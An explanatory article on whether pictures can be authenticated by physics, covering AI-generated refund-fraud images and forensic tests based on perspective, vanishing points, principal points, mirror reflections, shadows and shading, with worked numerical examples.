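# Can AI systems reliably judge whether a picture is physically authentic?

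## What does it mean for a picture to be physically authentic?

Image authentication means checking whether a picture is what someone presents it as. Courts, newsrooms, insurers and online shops all do it. For most of the history of photography, the main worries were retouching and composites, which are pictures assembled from parts of several others. Now anyone can also type a sentence and get an AI-generated image. Physics-based forensics tests whether a picture is consistent with the geometry and optics of image formation. A camera maps the world onto a flat surface by fixed rules, and a picture made another way may break them.

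In early 2026, a customer of Boll & Branch, an American home goods brand, complained that a set of sheets had arrived torn and sent pictures as proof. According to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the chief executive, Scott Tannen, became suspicious because the rip did not look like the way cotton frays and one image carried an AI watermark. A review of other recent complaints found a handful more such cases. This kind of refund claim is now common. Song's *AI Refund Scam* (2026) describes a customer who asked a Los Angeles pizzeria for a refund for a burnt pizza that existed only in a generated photo. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), an entry in a public log of AI incidents, describes fake pictures of damaged goods on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac.

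Whoever decides on the refund can put three questions to the picture:

- Is it physically consistent? In other words, could the visible shadows, reflections and lines all come from one real scene seen by one camera?
- What is its origin? Perhaps a camera took it and nobody has altered it since, perhaps someone edited it, perhaps an AI model generated it.
- Is the claim true? The claim is what somebody says the picture shows, including the place, time and event. Here it is that these sheets came out of the box torn.

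In ordinary speech, "physically authentic" combines the first two meanings, and people often take it to include the third. Tannen's clues show why separating them is useful. The watermark is evidence of the picture's origin. The fraying is a looser kind of physical clue, about how a material behaves, and only someone who knows cotton can use it. Neither clue settles whether the sheets arrived torn. A customer whose sheets did arrive torn might have thrown them out and generated a picture afterwards, and a customer who cut up a good set could send an unaltered photo.

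A picture can also be partly real and partly AI-generated. Lu reported in the South China Morning Post that some Chinese shoppers photographed the fruit they had received and then asked an AI tool to make it look mouldy. The fruit, the table and the light in such a picture are real, but the mould that the refund depends on is fake.

### Four ways for the answers to come apart

| Case | Physically consistent? | Origin | Claim |
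|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with a wrong shadow | No | Edited | Open |
| Generated image with no visible error | As far as anyone can see | Generated | Open, though the picture is no record of it |
| Staged scene | Yes | Camera, unaltered | False |
| Real photo with a false caption | Yes | Camera, unaltered | False |

Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics now at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed a composite picture in *Photo Forensics* (2015). Lines drawn from the shadows through the objects that cast them meet at one point, except for the lines from a car, which miss it. This shows that somebody added the car, but both the car and its surroundings may come from genuine photographs, and a car may well have stood on that spot on some other day.

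Generated images without visible errors are no longer unusual. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic laboratories, conceded in its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) that it was theoretically possible to generate a single frame of a person that no human would detect as virtual. Generators have improved since. Careful measurement may reveal faults that the eye misses, but an image with no measurable faults would still be a generated image.

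A staged scene is a real arrangement of objects or people that someone photographs to support a false claim. Real light falls on real objects and passes through a real lens, so a test of shadows or perspective will find no inconsistencies. SWGDE advises that detecting staging may take coordination with scene investigators, or a comparison with the actual place or with other images of it. For the sheets, that means getting them back and looking at the edge of the tear. With a false caption, even the scene is genuine. For example, someone might post a photo of last year's flood as today's, so that only the date in the text is wrong.

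Forensic laboratories distinguish whether a picture is authentic from whether the claim made about it is true, although their wording is inconsistent. SWGDE describes authentication as deciding whether imagery is "a true and accurate representation of subjects and events", which seems to include the claim. But the same passage excludes questions such as what happened and where the scene is, and assigns them to a separate discipline, image content analysis. A 2021 draft guide from OSAC, an American organisation that develops forensic standards, makes the same exclusion. So a laboratory can correctly report that a picture is authentic even if its caption is false. The guidance also separates authentication from checking a file's integrity. An examiner can use a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to verify that a copy matches the file it came from, but a match doesn't show whether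 the scene is real.

### How a camera forms an image

Physical tests use very little optics. Light travels in straight lines, so in the simplest camera, a dark box with a pinhole, exactly one ray from each visible point of the scene passes through the hole and lands on the flat surface behind it.

Put the pinhole at the origin and let the camera look along the Z axis, with X running sideways and Y upwards. The image surface lies at a distance f, the focal length. The ray from a scene point to the hole and the ray from the hole to the image form two triangles of the same shape, so the height in the image is to f as the height in the scene is to Z. The same holds sideways. A scene point (X, Y, Z) therefore lands at (fX/Z, fY/Z), the form in which Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, states the rule. (A real pinhole also turns the image upside down. The formula leaves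 out the minus sign, which makes no difference to the tests.)

Dividing by Z makes an object's image smaller the farther the object is from the camera. With a focal length of 50 millimetres, a post 1.2 metres tall makes an image 20 millimetres high from three metres away and 10 millimetres high from six. The gap between two railway rails shrinks in the image in the same way as the rails recede, so they converge on a single point, the vanishing point.

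A straight edge in the scene appears as a straight line in the picture, unless it points directly at the pinhole, in which case it appears as a dot. The edge and the pinhole define a plane that contains all the rays from the edge to the hole, and this plane cuts the flat image surface in a straight line. This is why an analyst can lay a ruler on a photograph and reason about the room in it.

The formula also shows that an image fixes the direction of each ray but not the distance along it. If X, Y and Z all double, the image point does not move. A 1:20 model car one metre from the camera therefore has the same outline as a full-sized car at twenty metres, and any single picture is compatible with infinitely many scenes.

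Real cameras differ slightly from the pinhole model. Lenses bend straight lines, usually most visibly near the edges of the frame, and phones merge several exposures into one picture or stitch a panorama that curves a straight kerb. Farid attributes small deviations from a common vanishing point to imprecise marking of the lines or to lens distortion, and treats large ones as a likely physical inconsistency. The boundary between small and large is partly a matter of judgement. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) suggest reducing the doubt by estimating the distortion and removing it, or by allowing wider margins for every line.

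### Who does the judging

An analyst can test a picture by measurement, marking points and lines on it and computing whether they fit one scene. This is slow work: Kee and colleagues gave five people with some photo-editing experience an hour of training in their shadow method, and the five then needed an average of thirty minutes per image. Early in the boom in generated images, Farid wrote in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI* that matching objects to their shadows or reflections was relatively simple for a human analyst but could not yet be automated, which ruled the method out for the mass of daily uploads. The advantage of the method is that others can inspect the analyst's work, and anyone who disagrees can point to the line that is in the wrong place.

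A signal-based detector is software that looks for statistical traces of editing or generation in the pixels. It is automatic and fast, and it mostly addresses a picture's origin. Resizing and compression can erase these traces, but they don't remove a misplaced shadow.

A multimodal model is a general AI model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can ask it any of the three questions, or all at once, and it usually gives reasons. The last judge is the untrained viewer, who is whoever opens the complaint or scrolls past the post. This person often has knowledge that the other judges lack, as Tannen did about cotton, but people are poor at noticing even large lighting errors in a complicated scene.

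Two further aids depend on steps that somebody takes when the picture is made. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how the file was made and changed. A watermark is a signal, usually hidden, that a generator puts into its images so that software can recognise them later. In a simplified example from Farid, the generator gives every tenth pixel an even colour value. The change is too small to see, and the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. Both aids concern the picture's origin, and Farid says this approach is "agnostic as to the truthfulness" of the content.

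### How to score a judge

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund photos, of which 900 are authentic and 100 are false, meaning someone edited or generated them.

| | Judge flags as false | Judge accepts as authentic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pictures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Authentic pictures | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of false pictures that the judge flags as false, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of authentic pictures that the judge accepts as authentic, here 810 out of 900, or 90%. Both measures are needed. This judge is right about 890 of the 1,000 pictures, or 89%. A judge who accepted every picture would be right about 900, with a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero.

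Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The judge in the table raised 170 flags, of which 80 (47%) were correct. If it had reported 90% confidence in each flag, it would have been badly overconfident. Reporting about 47% would have made its calibration on those flags excellent without changing its sensitivity or specificity.

A judge that is too quick to call photos fake wrongly flags honest customers, like the 90 in the lower left cell. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, warns against overcorrecting to the point of delaying or wrongly denying legitimate claims. The table also misses some deception. It counts the photo from the customer with the scissors as authentic, because a camera took it and nobody altered it. A published sensitivity figure covers only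 the kinds of falsehood that the testers included.

A method's sensitivity also varies from case to case. Kee and colleagues simulated about a million composites of a computer-rendered scene, with some objects lit from one position and the rest from another. When the test used ten shadow constraints, each of which narrows down where the light can be, the two light directions had to differ by 100 degrees for it to catch 80% of the fakes. With fifty constraints, 10 degrees was enough. Specificity was 100% throughout because correct constraints from a consistent scene always agree. It could be lower in practice, since people make mistakes, and one of the five trainees used an invalid constraint.

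### Failing a test and passing one

A proven physical violation is evidence that a picture is not authentic, but passing every physical test does not show that it is.

If one camera photographed one real scene under a single light, and nobody altered the picture, then the shadows are all consistent with one light position. Inconsistent shadows mean that at least one of those conditions is false, but consistent shadows don't prove that they all hold, because something else may have produced the consistency. Kee and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency as evidence of tampering, and consistency as showing only that the shadows are physically plausible. They also made an altered picture that passed their test, using Photoshop to shift a toy robot's shadow along the rays from the light, even though the shift distorted the shadow.

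They ran the same test on the famous photograph from the 1969 moon landing, whose shadows conspiracy theorists have called impossible. The shadows are consistent with a single light source, which refutes that argument for a hoax. The test alone does not show that anyone stood on the moon, which we know from other evidence. It works for a nearby lamp as well as for the sun, so a photograph taken in a studio with one lamp would also pass.

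A second lamp, a badly placed mark or uncorrected lens distortion can make an unaltered photo look inconsistent, so an analyst has to rule these out before calling a mismatch a proven violation. A proven violation is evidence that the picture is not an unaltered record of one scene, but a claim the picture is used to support may still be true.

Passing is still some evidence that a picture is authentic. In simulations by Kee and colleagues, a light placed at random satisfied a single shadow constraint 73% of the time and a set of twenty only 1% of the time, so a careless forger would be very unlikely to satisfy twenty. But a forger who knows the method can run it before publishing and fix whatever fails, as its inventors admit. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who might have made the picture, and with what skill and tools. SWGDE tells examiners to weigh these factors. It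 holds that nobody can prove the absence of manipulation, but that a thorough examination can find manipulation unlikely.

It also recommends examining a series of images or a video instead of a single still, since a skilled manipulation of one frame may escape detection. Debevoise lists similar checks for insurers. Photos from several angles, with an object of known size in the frame, restore some of the depth and scale that a single image loses. A live video call lets the adjuster tell the claimant where to point the camera, and a site visit removes the need for a picture.

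## How do perspective and reflections expose a false picture?

Examiners often have only one picture to work with, and its straight lines are a good place to start. The pinhole formula determines where the parallel edges of floor tiles, kerbs and window frames must meet in the image, and where the lines joining objects to their mirror reflections must meet. Someone who pastes in a van or paints a reflection by eye is unlikely to make these lines meet at the right point.

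### Where parallel lines meet

Take a straight line in the scene that starts at the point (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After t steps along it, the line has reached (X₀ + ta, Y₀ + tb, Z₀ + tc). The pinhole formula, which sends (X, Y, Z) to (fX/Z, fY/Z), places that point in the image at

x = f(X₀ + ta) / (Z₀ + tc), y = f(Y₀ + tb) / (Z₀ + tc).

As t grows, the starting point matters less and less, and the image point approaches

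(fa/c, fb/c).

X₀, Y₀ and Z₀ no longer appear, so all lines with this direction converge on the same image point, wherever they lie in the scene. The University of Washington course slides *Projective Geometry* (2008) define this point, called the vanishing point, as the projection of a point at infinity.

For example, if the camera points straight along a railway, both rails have the direction (0, 0, 1) and converge toward (0, 0), the middle of the picture.

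If c is zero, the lines run parallel to the sensor and the formula gives no finite point. Such lines stay parallel in the picture, like the window sills of a house photographed straight on. In many other pictures the vanishing point falls outside the frame, so the analyst has to extend the lines past the edge of the picture to find it.

Farid lists four rules for an analyst:

- Parallel lines that recede from the camera converge on one vanishing point.
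- Parallel lines on parallel planes share that point. If a box stands square on a tiled floor, its top edges converge with the gaps between the tiles.
- The vanishing points of all lines on one plane lie on a single straight line, the vanishing line.
- Parallel planes share a vanishing line, so a level table top has the same one as the floor.

The last two rules also follow from the formula. If the direction (n₁, n₂, n₃) is perpendicular to the plane, the direction (a, b, c) of any line in the plane satisfies n₁a + n₂b + n₃c = 0. Multiplying by f/c gives n₁x + n₂y + n₃f = 0, where (x, y) is the line's vanishing point. This is the equation of a straight line in the image, and it doesn't depend on the plane's height or distance. For level ground, this line is the horizon.

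Checking the vanishing line requires less knowledge of the scene. Nobody can tell from a photo whether a kitchen cabinet stands exactly square to the floor tiles, and if it doesn't, its edges will have their own vanishing point even in an authentic picture. But the cabinet's top is probably level, and if so, that point must still lie on the horizon. Forensic Focus' *How To Perform Geometrical Analysis And Check Perspective In Amped Authenticate*, a guide to a commercial forensic program, examines such a kitchen. The lines of the floor tiles are consistent with one another, and so are those within each set on the furniture. Yet no single line passes through all the vanishing points, because the one for the floor lies far below the others. Farid found the same mix of local consistency and global inconsistency in kitchens from an early image generator.

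### Finding the point nearest to several lines

Two lines that aren't parallel always cross somewhere, so the test needs a third line, which can miss the crossing. In practice the third line always misses slightly because nobody marks lines perfectly, so Farid computes the point closest to all the lines.

Describe line number i by any point pᵢ on it and by nᵢ, a vector of length one at right angles to it. The distance from a candidate point v to the line is then |nᵢᵀ(v − pᵢ)|. Squaring these distances and adding them up gives the total error:

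E(v) = Σ (nᵢᵀ(v − pᵢ))².

Setting the derivative to zero yields the best point:

v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ.

Each nᵢnᵢᵀ is a two-by-two matrix, so a spreadsheet can do the calculation. Farid measures distance at right angles to each line so the lines' orientation doesn't affect the result. If all the lines are parallel, the sum of these matrices has no inverse and there is no finite crossing point.

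The computation always returns some point, however badly the lines disagree. The evidence is in how far each line passes from it.

### The principal point

The principal point is where the camera's optical axis meets the sensor. It usually lies at or near the middle of the picture and is the origin (0, 0) in the pinhole formula. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017) explains how to recover it from a scene with three mutually perpendicular sets of parallel lines, such as the edges of a building. The vanishing points of these sets form a triangle. From each corner, the analyst draws the altitude, the line that meets the opposite side at a right angle. The three altitudes cross at the principal point.

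If the vanishing points v₁, v₂ and v₃ are measured from the principal point, the rays from the pinhole towards them have the directions (v₁, f), (v₂, f) and (v₃, f), where f is the focal length. These rays are perpendicular to one another, so the dot product of any two, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is zero. This gives v₁·v₂ + f² = 0 and v₁·v₃ + f² = 0. Subtracting one from the other leaves v₁·(v₂ − v₃) = 0, so the line from the principal point to v₁ is at right angles to the side joining v₂ and v₃. The principal point therefore lies on the altitude from v₁, and by the same argument it lies on the other two.

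A photograph has one principal point, so estimates of it from different objects in the picture should agree. Iuliani, Fanfani and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability assessment of principal point estimates for forensic applications*, pasted a blue police cabin into a photo of a palace. The cabin and the palace shared one vanishing point, so checking that point alone found nothing wrong. But the principal points computed from the two buildings were far apart.

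The principal point can also reveal cropping. Cutting a strip off one side moves the middle of the picture but leaves the principal point where it was in the scene. Cropping can change what a picture seems to show. *A Vision-based Fully Automated Approach to Robust Image Cropping Detection* (Fanfani, Iuliani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a press photograph of an Iraqi soldier who had surrendered to American troops. Depending on which side an editor cuts away, the Americans appear to be threatening him or looking after him. But cropping is routine and mostly innocent, so an off-centre principal point is weak evidence of deceit. This check also can't detect an equal cut on all sides, because the principal point stays in the middle.

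The check is much less reliable when a picture's perspective is weak. Iuliani and colleagues had 25 people mark lines on twelve photographs, three lines for each of the three directions. They measured the strength of the perspective by finding the widest angle between any two lines leading to each vanishing point, then taking the smallest of those three angles. When this angle was below 1.5 degrees, the horizontal position of the estimated principal point had a standard deviation of 436 pixels. The standard deviation fell to 39 pixels for angles between 1.5 and 4 degrees, and to 30 pixels for larger angles. With the same threshold for how far the principal point may lie from the centre, the check wrongly reported cropping 3% of the time in the middle group and 73% of the time in the weakest.

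Widening the angle between lines reduces the scatter more than adding lines does. In simulations with an angle of five degrees, using five lines per direction instead of two reduced the scatter only from about 19 pixels to 17, while using two lines that met at 20 degrees reduced it to 6. An analyst should therefore look for a few lines that are well spread out in angle.

Compression does much less harm. The group uploaded a photo to Facebook at low quality. This shrank the image from 2592 × 1944 pixels to 972 × 729 and the file from 1.4 megabytes to 80 kilobytes. The results hardly changed, except for slight crops where only narrow angles were available.

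### Why a mirror gives the same kind of test

Light reflected by a flat mirror reaches a camera exactly as if it came from a second object behind the glass. In American Scientist's example of a chess pawn, the virtual pawn is the same size as the real one and as far behind the mirror as the real one is in front. Windows and highly polished table tops reflect light in the same way.

Let P be a point on the pawn, d its distance from the mirror, and m the direction perpendicular to the glass, pointing into the room. The virtual copy of P is then at P − 2dm, so the line from P to its copy runs along m. This is true for every point of every object in front of that mirror, so all these lines are parallel in the scene. In the picture they must share a vanishing point, like the rails.

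*Exposing Photo Manipulation With Inconsistent Reflections* (O'Brien and Farid, 2012) turned this into a forensic technique. The user marks points on an object and the same points on its reflection. The technique needs few assumptions about the rest of the scene, and resizing, colour changes and lossy compression have little effect on it. O'Brien and Farid demonstrated it on plausible forgeries of their own and on commercially produced ones.

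A forger struggles to judge by eye where a reflection belongs. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Farid recalls riding the subway as a student, seeing a passenger's reflection in the window, then turning to find the person sitting somewhere other than he expected. Photo-editing software doesn't help much either, because it works on a flat picture and the reflection's correct position depends on the depth of the scene. Image generators also have trouble with reflections. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) calls mirrors a persistent failure case, and Amped Software's *New Research on Shadows and Reflections Presented at WIFS 2024* (2025) reports inconsistent reflections in four of ten test images from Midjourney.

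A rectangular mirror is especially useful because it is enough by itself to compute the principal point. Its edges give two perpendicular directions, and the lines joining objects to their reflections give the third. The analyst can then compare this principal point with the one computed from the walls or furniture. Shadows follow similar geometry: lines joining points on objects to their shadows meet at the image of the lamp or the sun.

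### An example in pixels

Suppose an analyst has marked three points on objects in a room and the same three points in a mirror:

| Point on the object | Its reflection |
|---|---|
| (100, 500) | (400, 400) |
| (200, 800) | (600, 500) |
| (400, 1000) | (700, 600) |

Along the first joining line, y drops by 100 for every 300 pixels to the right, and the line reaches (1000, 200) at 600 pixels to the right of the reflection. The second line drops by 300 for every 400 pixels and reaches the same point at 400 pixels to the right of its reflection. The third drops by 400 for every 300 pixels and also passes through (1000, 200), so the reflections are consistent with one flat mirror.

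Now suppose a forger painted the last reflection at (700, 680), 80 pixels from its correct position. The third line then drops by only 320 pixels for every 300 pixels across, so at x = 1000 it is at y = 360. It misses the crossing point by 160 pixels measured vertically, or about 109 pixels measured at right angles to the line.

For the altered picture, the least-squares formula moves the best point to about (1181, 122), and the three lines miss it by about 17, 46 and 31 pixels. Somewhat surprisingly, the second line misses by the most, even though it wasn't altered. The formula spreads the error over all the lines, so with only three, an analyst can see that they don't meet at a single point but not which one is wrong. If several more joining lines pass through (1000, 200), the altered line becomes easy to identify.

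This test misses some errors no matter how many lines the analyst draws. If the forger had put the last reflection at (730, 560), its depth behind the mirror would be wrong, but it would still lie on the correct line, so all three lines would meet.

### Setting a tolerance

How large a miss counts as a violation depends on how precisely the analyst can mark the points and how much the geometry magnifies marking errors. In the unaltered example, the crossing point is two or three times as far from each object point as the reflection is, so any marking error is larger by the time the line reaches the crossing point. If all six marks were two pixels off, each in the worst direction, the third line would miss the crossing of the other two by about 27 pixels. An analyst who trusts the marks to within two pixels might therefore set the tolerance at 30 pixels. The forged reflection produces a miss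 of 109 pixels, far beyond that tolerance. A reflection painted only 20 pixels from its proper place would produce a miss of about 25 pixels and pass the test.

Forensic software can build this margin into the marks. In the program that Forensic Focus describes, the analyst marks a line and then widens it into a wedge that covers every direction the line might plausibly have, given the resolution. The program then looks for a region where all the wedges overlap. If there is one, the vanishing point lies somewhere inside it, and if there isn't, the program reports an inconsistency. The analyst chooses the width of the wedges, and wider ones lower the risk of a false alarm but let more forgeries through.

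Fanfani and colleagues estimate the margin by simulation. Their program automatically finds the lines in a picture, then repeatedly moves one end of each by a small random amount, typically about 0.3 pixels, and recomputes the principal point. In one uncropped photo whose vertical lines were almost parallel, 1,000 repetitions produced a cloud of points that stretched far to the sides. Some points were near the true position and others very far from it, so any single estimate would have been nearly worthless. The program therefore bases its measure of cropping on the whole cloud.

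It also stops without a verdict on pictures that don't suit the method. The warning signs include a triangle of vanishing points with an angle of more than 90 degrees, which three perpendicular directions can't produce, and a first estimate more than half the picture's diagonal from the centre. A human analyst also needs the option of giving no verdict. Iuliani and colleagues examined two pictures from the web whose principal points were suspiciously far from the centre. The perspective angle was 4.8 degrees in the first and 1.2 in the second. They judged that someone had probably cropped the first, and confirmed this when they found the original online. They drew no conclusion about the second.

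### How an authentic photo fails

The simplest cause of a false alarm is a mismatched pair of points. The corner of a box is easy to find again in a mirror, but a spot on a sleeve or a round vase is not, because the mirror shows the object from another side. Even the outline of the vase consists of different surface points in the reflection than in the direct view. Farid recommends matching distinct shapes, such as the corner of a cube or the tip of a cone.

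When two lines are nearly parallel in the picture, a small marking error can move their estimated crossing point a long way. Two lines that start 100 pixels apart and converge at half a degree meet about 11,500 pixels away. If the analyst marked one of them along 300 pixels of its length and was one pixel off at one end, the line turns by about 0.19 degrees. The crossing point then moves to about 8,300 or 18,500 pixels away, depending on the direction of the error. An analyst who expects two such estimates to agree will mistake the marking error for an inconsistency in the picture. Forensic Focus therefore advises choosing lines that visibly converge.

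Lens distortion has a similar effect, but careful marking doesn't correct it. If the lens makes a straight shelf, 600 pixels long in the picture, bow by three pixels in the middle, the left and right halves point in directions more than one degree apart. Lines extended 2,000 pixels in those directions end up about 40 pixels apart, so the distortion has to be removed first or the margins widened.

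Cropping doesn't affect whether lines meet, because it doesn't move pixels relative to each other. But it can shift the centre of the picture away from the principal point, which misleads anyone who assumes the two coincide. An off-centre principal point therefore suggests that someone either cropped the picture or assembled it from parts. Only a disagreement between principal points within the same picture is evidence specifically of a composite.

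The reflection test also assumes a single flat mirror. A curved surface, such as a car door or a spoon, faces different directions at different points, so the lines joining objects to their reflections are no longer parallel. Predicting the reflections then requires knowing the mirror's shape. *Analytical Modeling of Vanishing Points and Curves in Catadioptric Cameras* (2018), which covers cameras that view a scene by way of a mirror, computes vanishing points from the mirror's equation. Two flat mirrors at an angle each have their own vanishing point, so an analyst who mixes their lines will find a contradiction in an authentic photo. The test generally fails for a reflection of a reflection, because the lines from objects to their doubly reflected copies usually aren't parallel.

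Analysis of reflections assumes that a picture records a single moment, which isn't always true of phone photos. In 2023 the British actor and comedian Tessa Coates shared an iPhone photo of herself trying on a wedding dress in front of two mirrors. As PetaPixel's *‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Shows Three Versions of the Same* (2023) describes it, Coates has one arm up and one down, her reflection on the left has both arms down, and the one on the right holds both hands at her waist. A line from her raised hand to the same hand in the mirror would fall far from the point where such lines should meet. According to TechRadar's *Mystery solved*, many people blamed the way phones process several frames into one picture, and a technician in an Apple store told Coates much the same. PetaPixel's *Mystery of ‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Solved* (2023) found it more plausible that the phone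 was in panorama mode, which stitches together frames taken one after another, and that Coates moved in between. A man named Korkmaz proposed this explanation and easily reproduced the effect in a bathroom mirror. Korkmaz also said that the phone doesn't label a picture as a panorama if the sweep was too short. Coates had said that the picture was not a panorama, so asking her would not have helped an analyst identify the cause.

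## How do shadows and shading expose a false picture?

Few pictures contain a mirror, but most pictures taken in sunshine contain shadows, which obey almost the same geometry as reflections. Shading, the gradual change in brightness across a curved surface, also gives information about the light, even when an object's shadow falls outside the frame. Anyone who pastes a person from one photo into another has to match both the shadow and the shading to the new scene.

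### From the shadow back to the light

A point on the ground is in shadow when something blocks the straight path between that point and the light. At the edge of a lamp post's shadow, this path just grazes the post, so the shadow point, the point on the post that casts it, and the light all lie on one line. Straight lines in space stay straight in a pinhole image, so the images of these three points also lie on one line. If the scene has a single light and an analyst draws several such lines, they meet at the image of that light, which is usually outside the frame.

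The shape of the surface the shadow falls on doesn't matter. In a street scene that Farid analysed, part of a road sign's shadow falls on the wall of a building, and the line from that shadow through the sign still points to the sun.

The order of the three points along the line depends on where the light is. Call the shadow point S, the object point O and the light L, with depths Z_S, Z_O and Z_L from the camera, and call their images s, o and l. O lies between S and L, so O = (1 − t)S + tL for some t between 0 and 1. Applying the pinhole formula gives

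o = [(1 − t)Z_S s + tZ_L l] / Z_O, with Z_O = (1 − t)Z_S + tZ_L.

This makes o a weighted average of s and l, with weights that add to one. If the light is in front of the camera, Z_L is positive, both weights are positive, and o lies between s and l, so the analyst draws a line from the shadow through the object to reach the light. If the light is behind the camera, Z_L is negative and so is the weight on l. The points then lie in the order o, s, l, and the analyst has to draw the line from the object through the shadow.

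When the sun is high behind the photographer, the lines meet in the lower half of the image plane, where the camera's own shadow would fall. Farid warns that this looks odd but is not evidence of forgery. If the light is directly above or beside the camera, Z_L is zero and the lines are parallel in the picture.

### Wedges and half-planes

The simple version of the test needs exact pairs of points. The tip of a cone and the tip of its shadow are easy to pair, but nobody can say exactly which point on a ball casts a given point of its shadow. Kee and colleagues designed their 2013 method for such cases. The analyst picks a point in the shadow and marks a wedge that covers every part of the object that might have cast it. An analyst who is unsure can widen the wedge to include the whole object, O'Brien told Inside Science, a science news service. The image of the light must lie somewhere inside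 the wedge, which continues past the edge of the picture.

The paper's example is a frame from a 2011 television commercial for the insurer Geico, in which a boy flies behind his parents. The tip of one shadow on the roof clearly belongs to a dormer window, so its wedge is narrow. A shadow on the garage roof could come from any of several points along a roof edge, so its wedge is wider. The wedges from the house and the parents overlap in one region, but the wedge from the boy's shadow misses that region.

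Attached shadows, the unlit sides of objects, give a weaker constraint. The boundary between the bright and dark sides runs where the surface is side-on to the light. An analyst who marks a short piece of this boundary knows that the light is on its bright side, but not how high it is. This confines the image of the light to a half-plane, the area on one side of a straight line. As with wedges, the side flips if the light is behind the camera. The analyst can use any surface that bulges locally, including a fold in a shirt. The program estimates the boundary's direction from the change in brightness around the chosen point, and the analyst accepts the estimate or rotates it slightly.

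### Checking every constraint at once

Each half-plane has one boundary line and each wedge has two. Describe line number i by a point pᵢ on it and a vector nᵢ of length one that points at right angles into the allowed side. The unknown image of the light, x, must then satisfy

nᵢ · (x − pᵢ) ≥ 0

for every line. To measure how badly a set of constraints disagrees, Kee and colleagues add a slack variable sᵢ to each inequality and look for the x that needs the least slack in total:

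minimise Σ sᵢ, subject to nᵢ · (x − pᵢ) ≥ −sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack sᵢ is the distance in pixels by which x lies on the wrong side of line i. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the minimum is zero, at least one light position satisfies all the constraints.

The light might also be behind the camera, so the program reverses every constraint, to −nᵢ · (x − pᵢ) ≥ −sᵢ, and solves the problem again. The shadows are consistent if either version has a solution with zero slack. The program can't reverse only some of the constraints, because a single light can't be both in front of the camera and behind it.

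For example, suppose an analyst marks three shadow points 100 pixels apart, with y running upwards:

| Shadow point | Wedge covers | If the light is in front | If the light is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | Straight up to 45° right | x ≥ 0, y ≥ x | x ≤ 0, y ≤ x |
| B (100, 0) | 45° left to straight up | x ≤ 100, y ≥ 100 − x | x ≥ 100, y ≤ 100 − x |
| C (200, 0) | Straight up to 45° right | x ≥ 200, y ≥ x − 200 | x ≤ 200, y ≤ x − 200 |

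If the light is in front, B requires x to be at most 100 and C requires it to be at least 200, so satisfying both takes at least 100 pixels of slack. If the light is behind, A and B conflict by the same amount. The three shadows therefore can't come from one light.

A single light can explain any two of the three shadows, so an analyst can't tell from this example which one is false. B and C conflict only if the light is in front of the camera, and a light behind it at (150, −100) satisfies both. Two wedges pointing away from each other therefore don't prove that the picture is false.

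A real case may have dozens of constraints, and the analyst wants to find the few that conflict. The program starts with two constraints chosen at random and keeps adding more until no light position satisfies them all. It repeats this from many random starts and keeps the smallest conflicting set it finds. A smaller set may exist, because finding the smallest with certainty can take exponentially long. In a composite with a figure of an angel, the program cut 31 constraints down to a handful that anyone can check by eye: the shadows that the angel's right wing and a fold of cloth cast on the cloth, and the shadow of her chin on her neck.

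### How many shadows are enough

A single wedge or half-plane rules out few light positions, so the method depends on combining many constraints. In the random-light simulations mentioned earlier, Kee and colleagues rendered a scene under 147 different lights. The median probability that another randomly placed light satisfied the scene's constraints was 0.25 with three constraints, 0.05 with eight and 0.01 with twenty.

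A forger who picks a source photo with similar lighting is harder to catch than one who picks a photo at random. In the simulated composites, catching 80% of the fakes required a lighting difference of 100 degrees with 10 constraints, but only 35 degrees with 20. Any part of a shadow can provide a constraint, so the researchers say it is fairly easy to find 50 in a typical image, which lowers the required difference to 10 degrees.

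These figures may understate what a careful analyst can do. The simulation drew its constraints at random, and about two thirds of them were the weaker half-planes. In a separate example, Kee and colleagues inserted a floating sphere from a scene where the light direction differed by a median of only 3.6 degrees. Eight constraints chosen by a person were enough to expose the insertion.

Wide wedges, though, can hide a forgery, so a consistent result doesn't prove that every object in a picture is authentic. In a photo of toys, the researchers inserted a duck-billed dinosaur and its shadow from another picture, and rotated an apple and a black container without changing their shadows. The test caught the dinosaur but missed the apple, because the apple's wedge was wide enough to include the light position that the other shadows implied.

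All five trainees mentioned earlier managed to analyse the toy scene. The one who had used an invalid constraint agreed in an interview that it was wrong, then finished the analysis without it. An informal trial this small can't give an error rate, but it illustrates how a second person can correct a mistake by looking at the marks.

The moon landing photograph is a good test because its shadows fall on rough ground, where a single sun can cast shadows of odd lengths and in different directions. The method doesn't require any assumptions about the shape of the ground. Kee and colleagues used the shadows of the astronaut's legs and of objects on the surface, along with attached shadows on the helmet and in a footprint. All the constraints overlap in one closed region of the image plane. A closed region is stronger evidence than one that stretches to infinity, because a forger would have to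 make any added shadow consistent with a smaller area.

### Estimating the light from shading

Shadows and shading both give evidence about the light in a picture, because shadows mark where it is blocked and shading varies with how brightly it falls elsewhere. Johnson and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting inconsistencies in lighting*, estimated the direction of a light from a single image. Their example is a composite of two people standing side by side. In such composites, it is often difficult to match the lighting of the two original photos.

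For a matte surface of uniform colour under one distant light, the brightness at a point is

I = L · N + A.

N is the vector of length one perpendicular to the surface. L points towards the light, and its length depends on the light's strength and the surface's reflectance. A is the ambient light, which is the same everywhere. The formula holds only where the surface faces the light.

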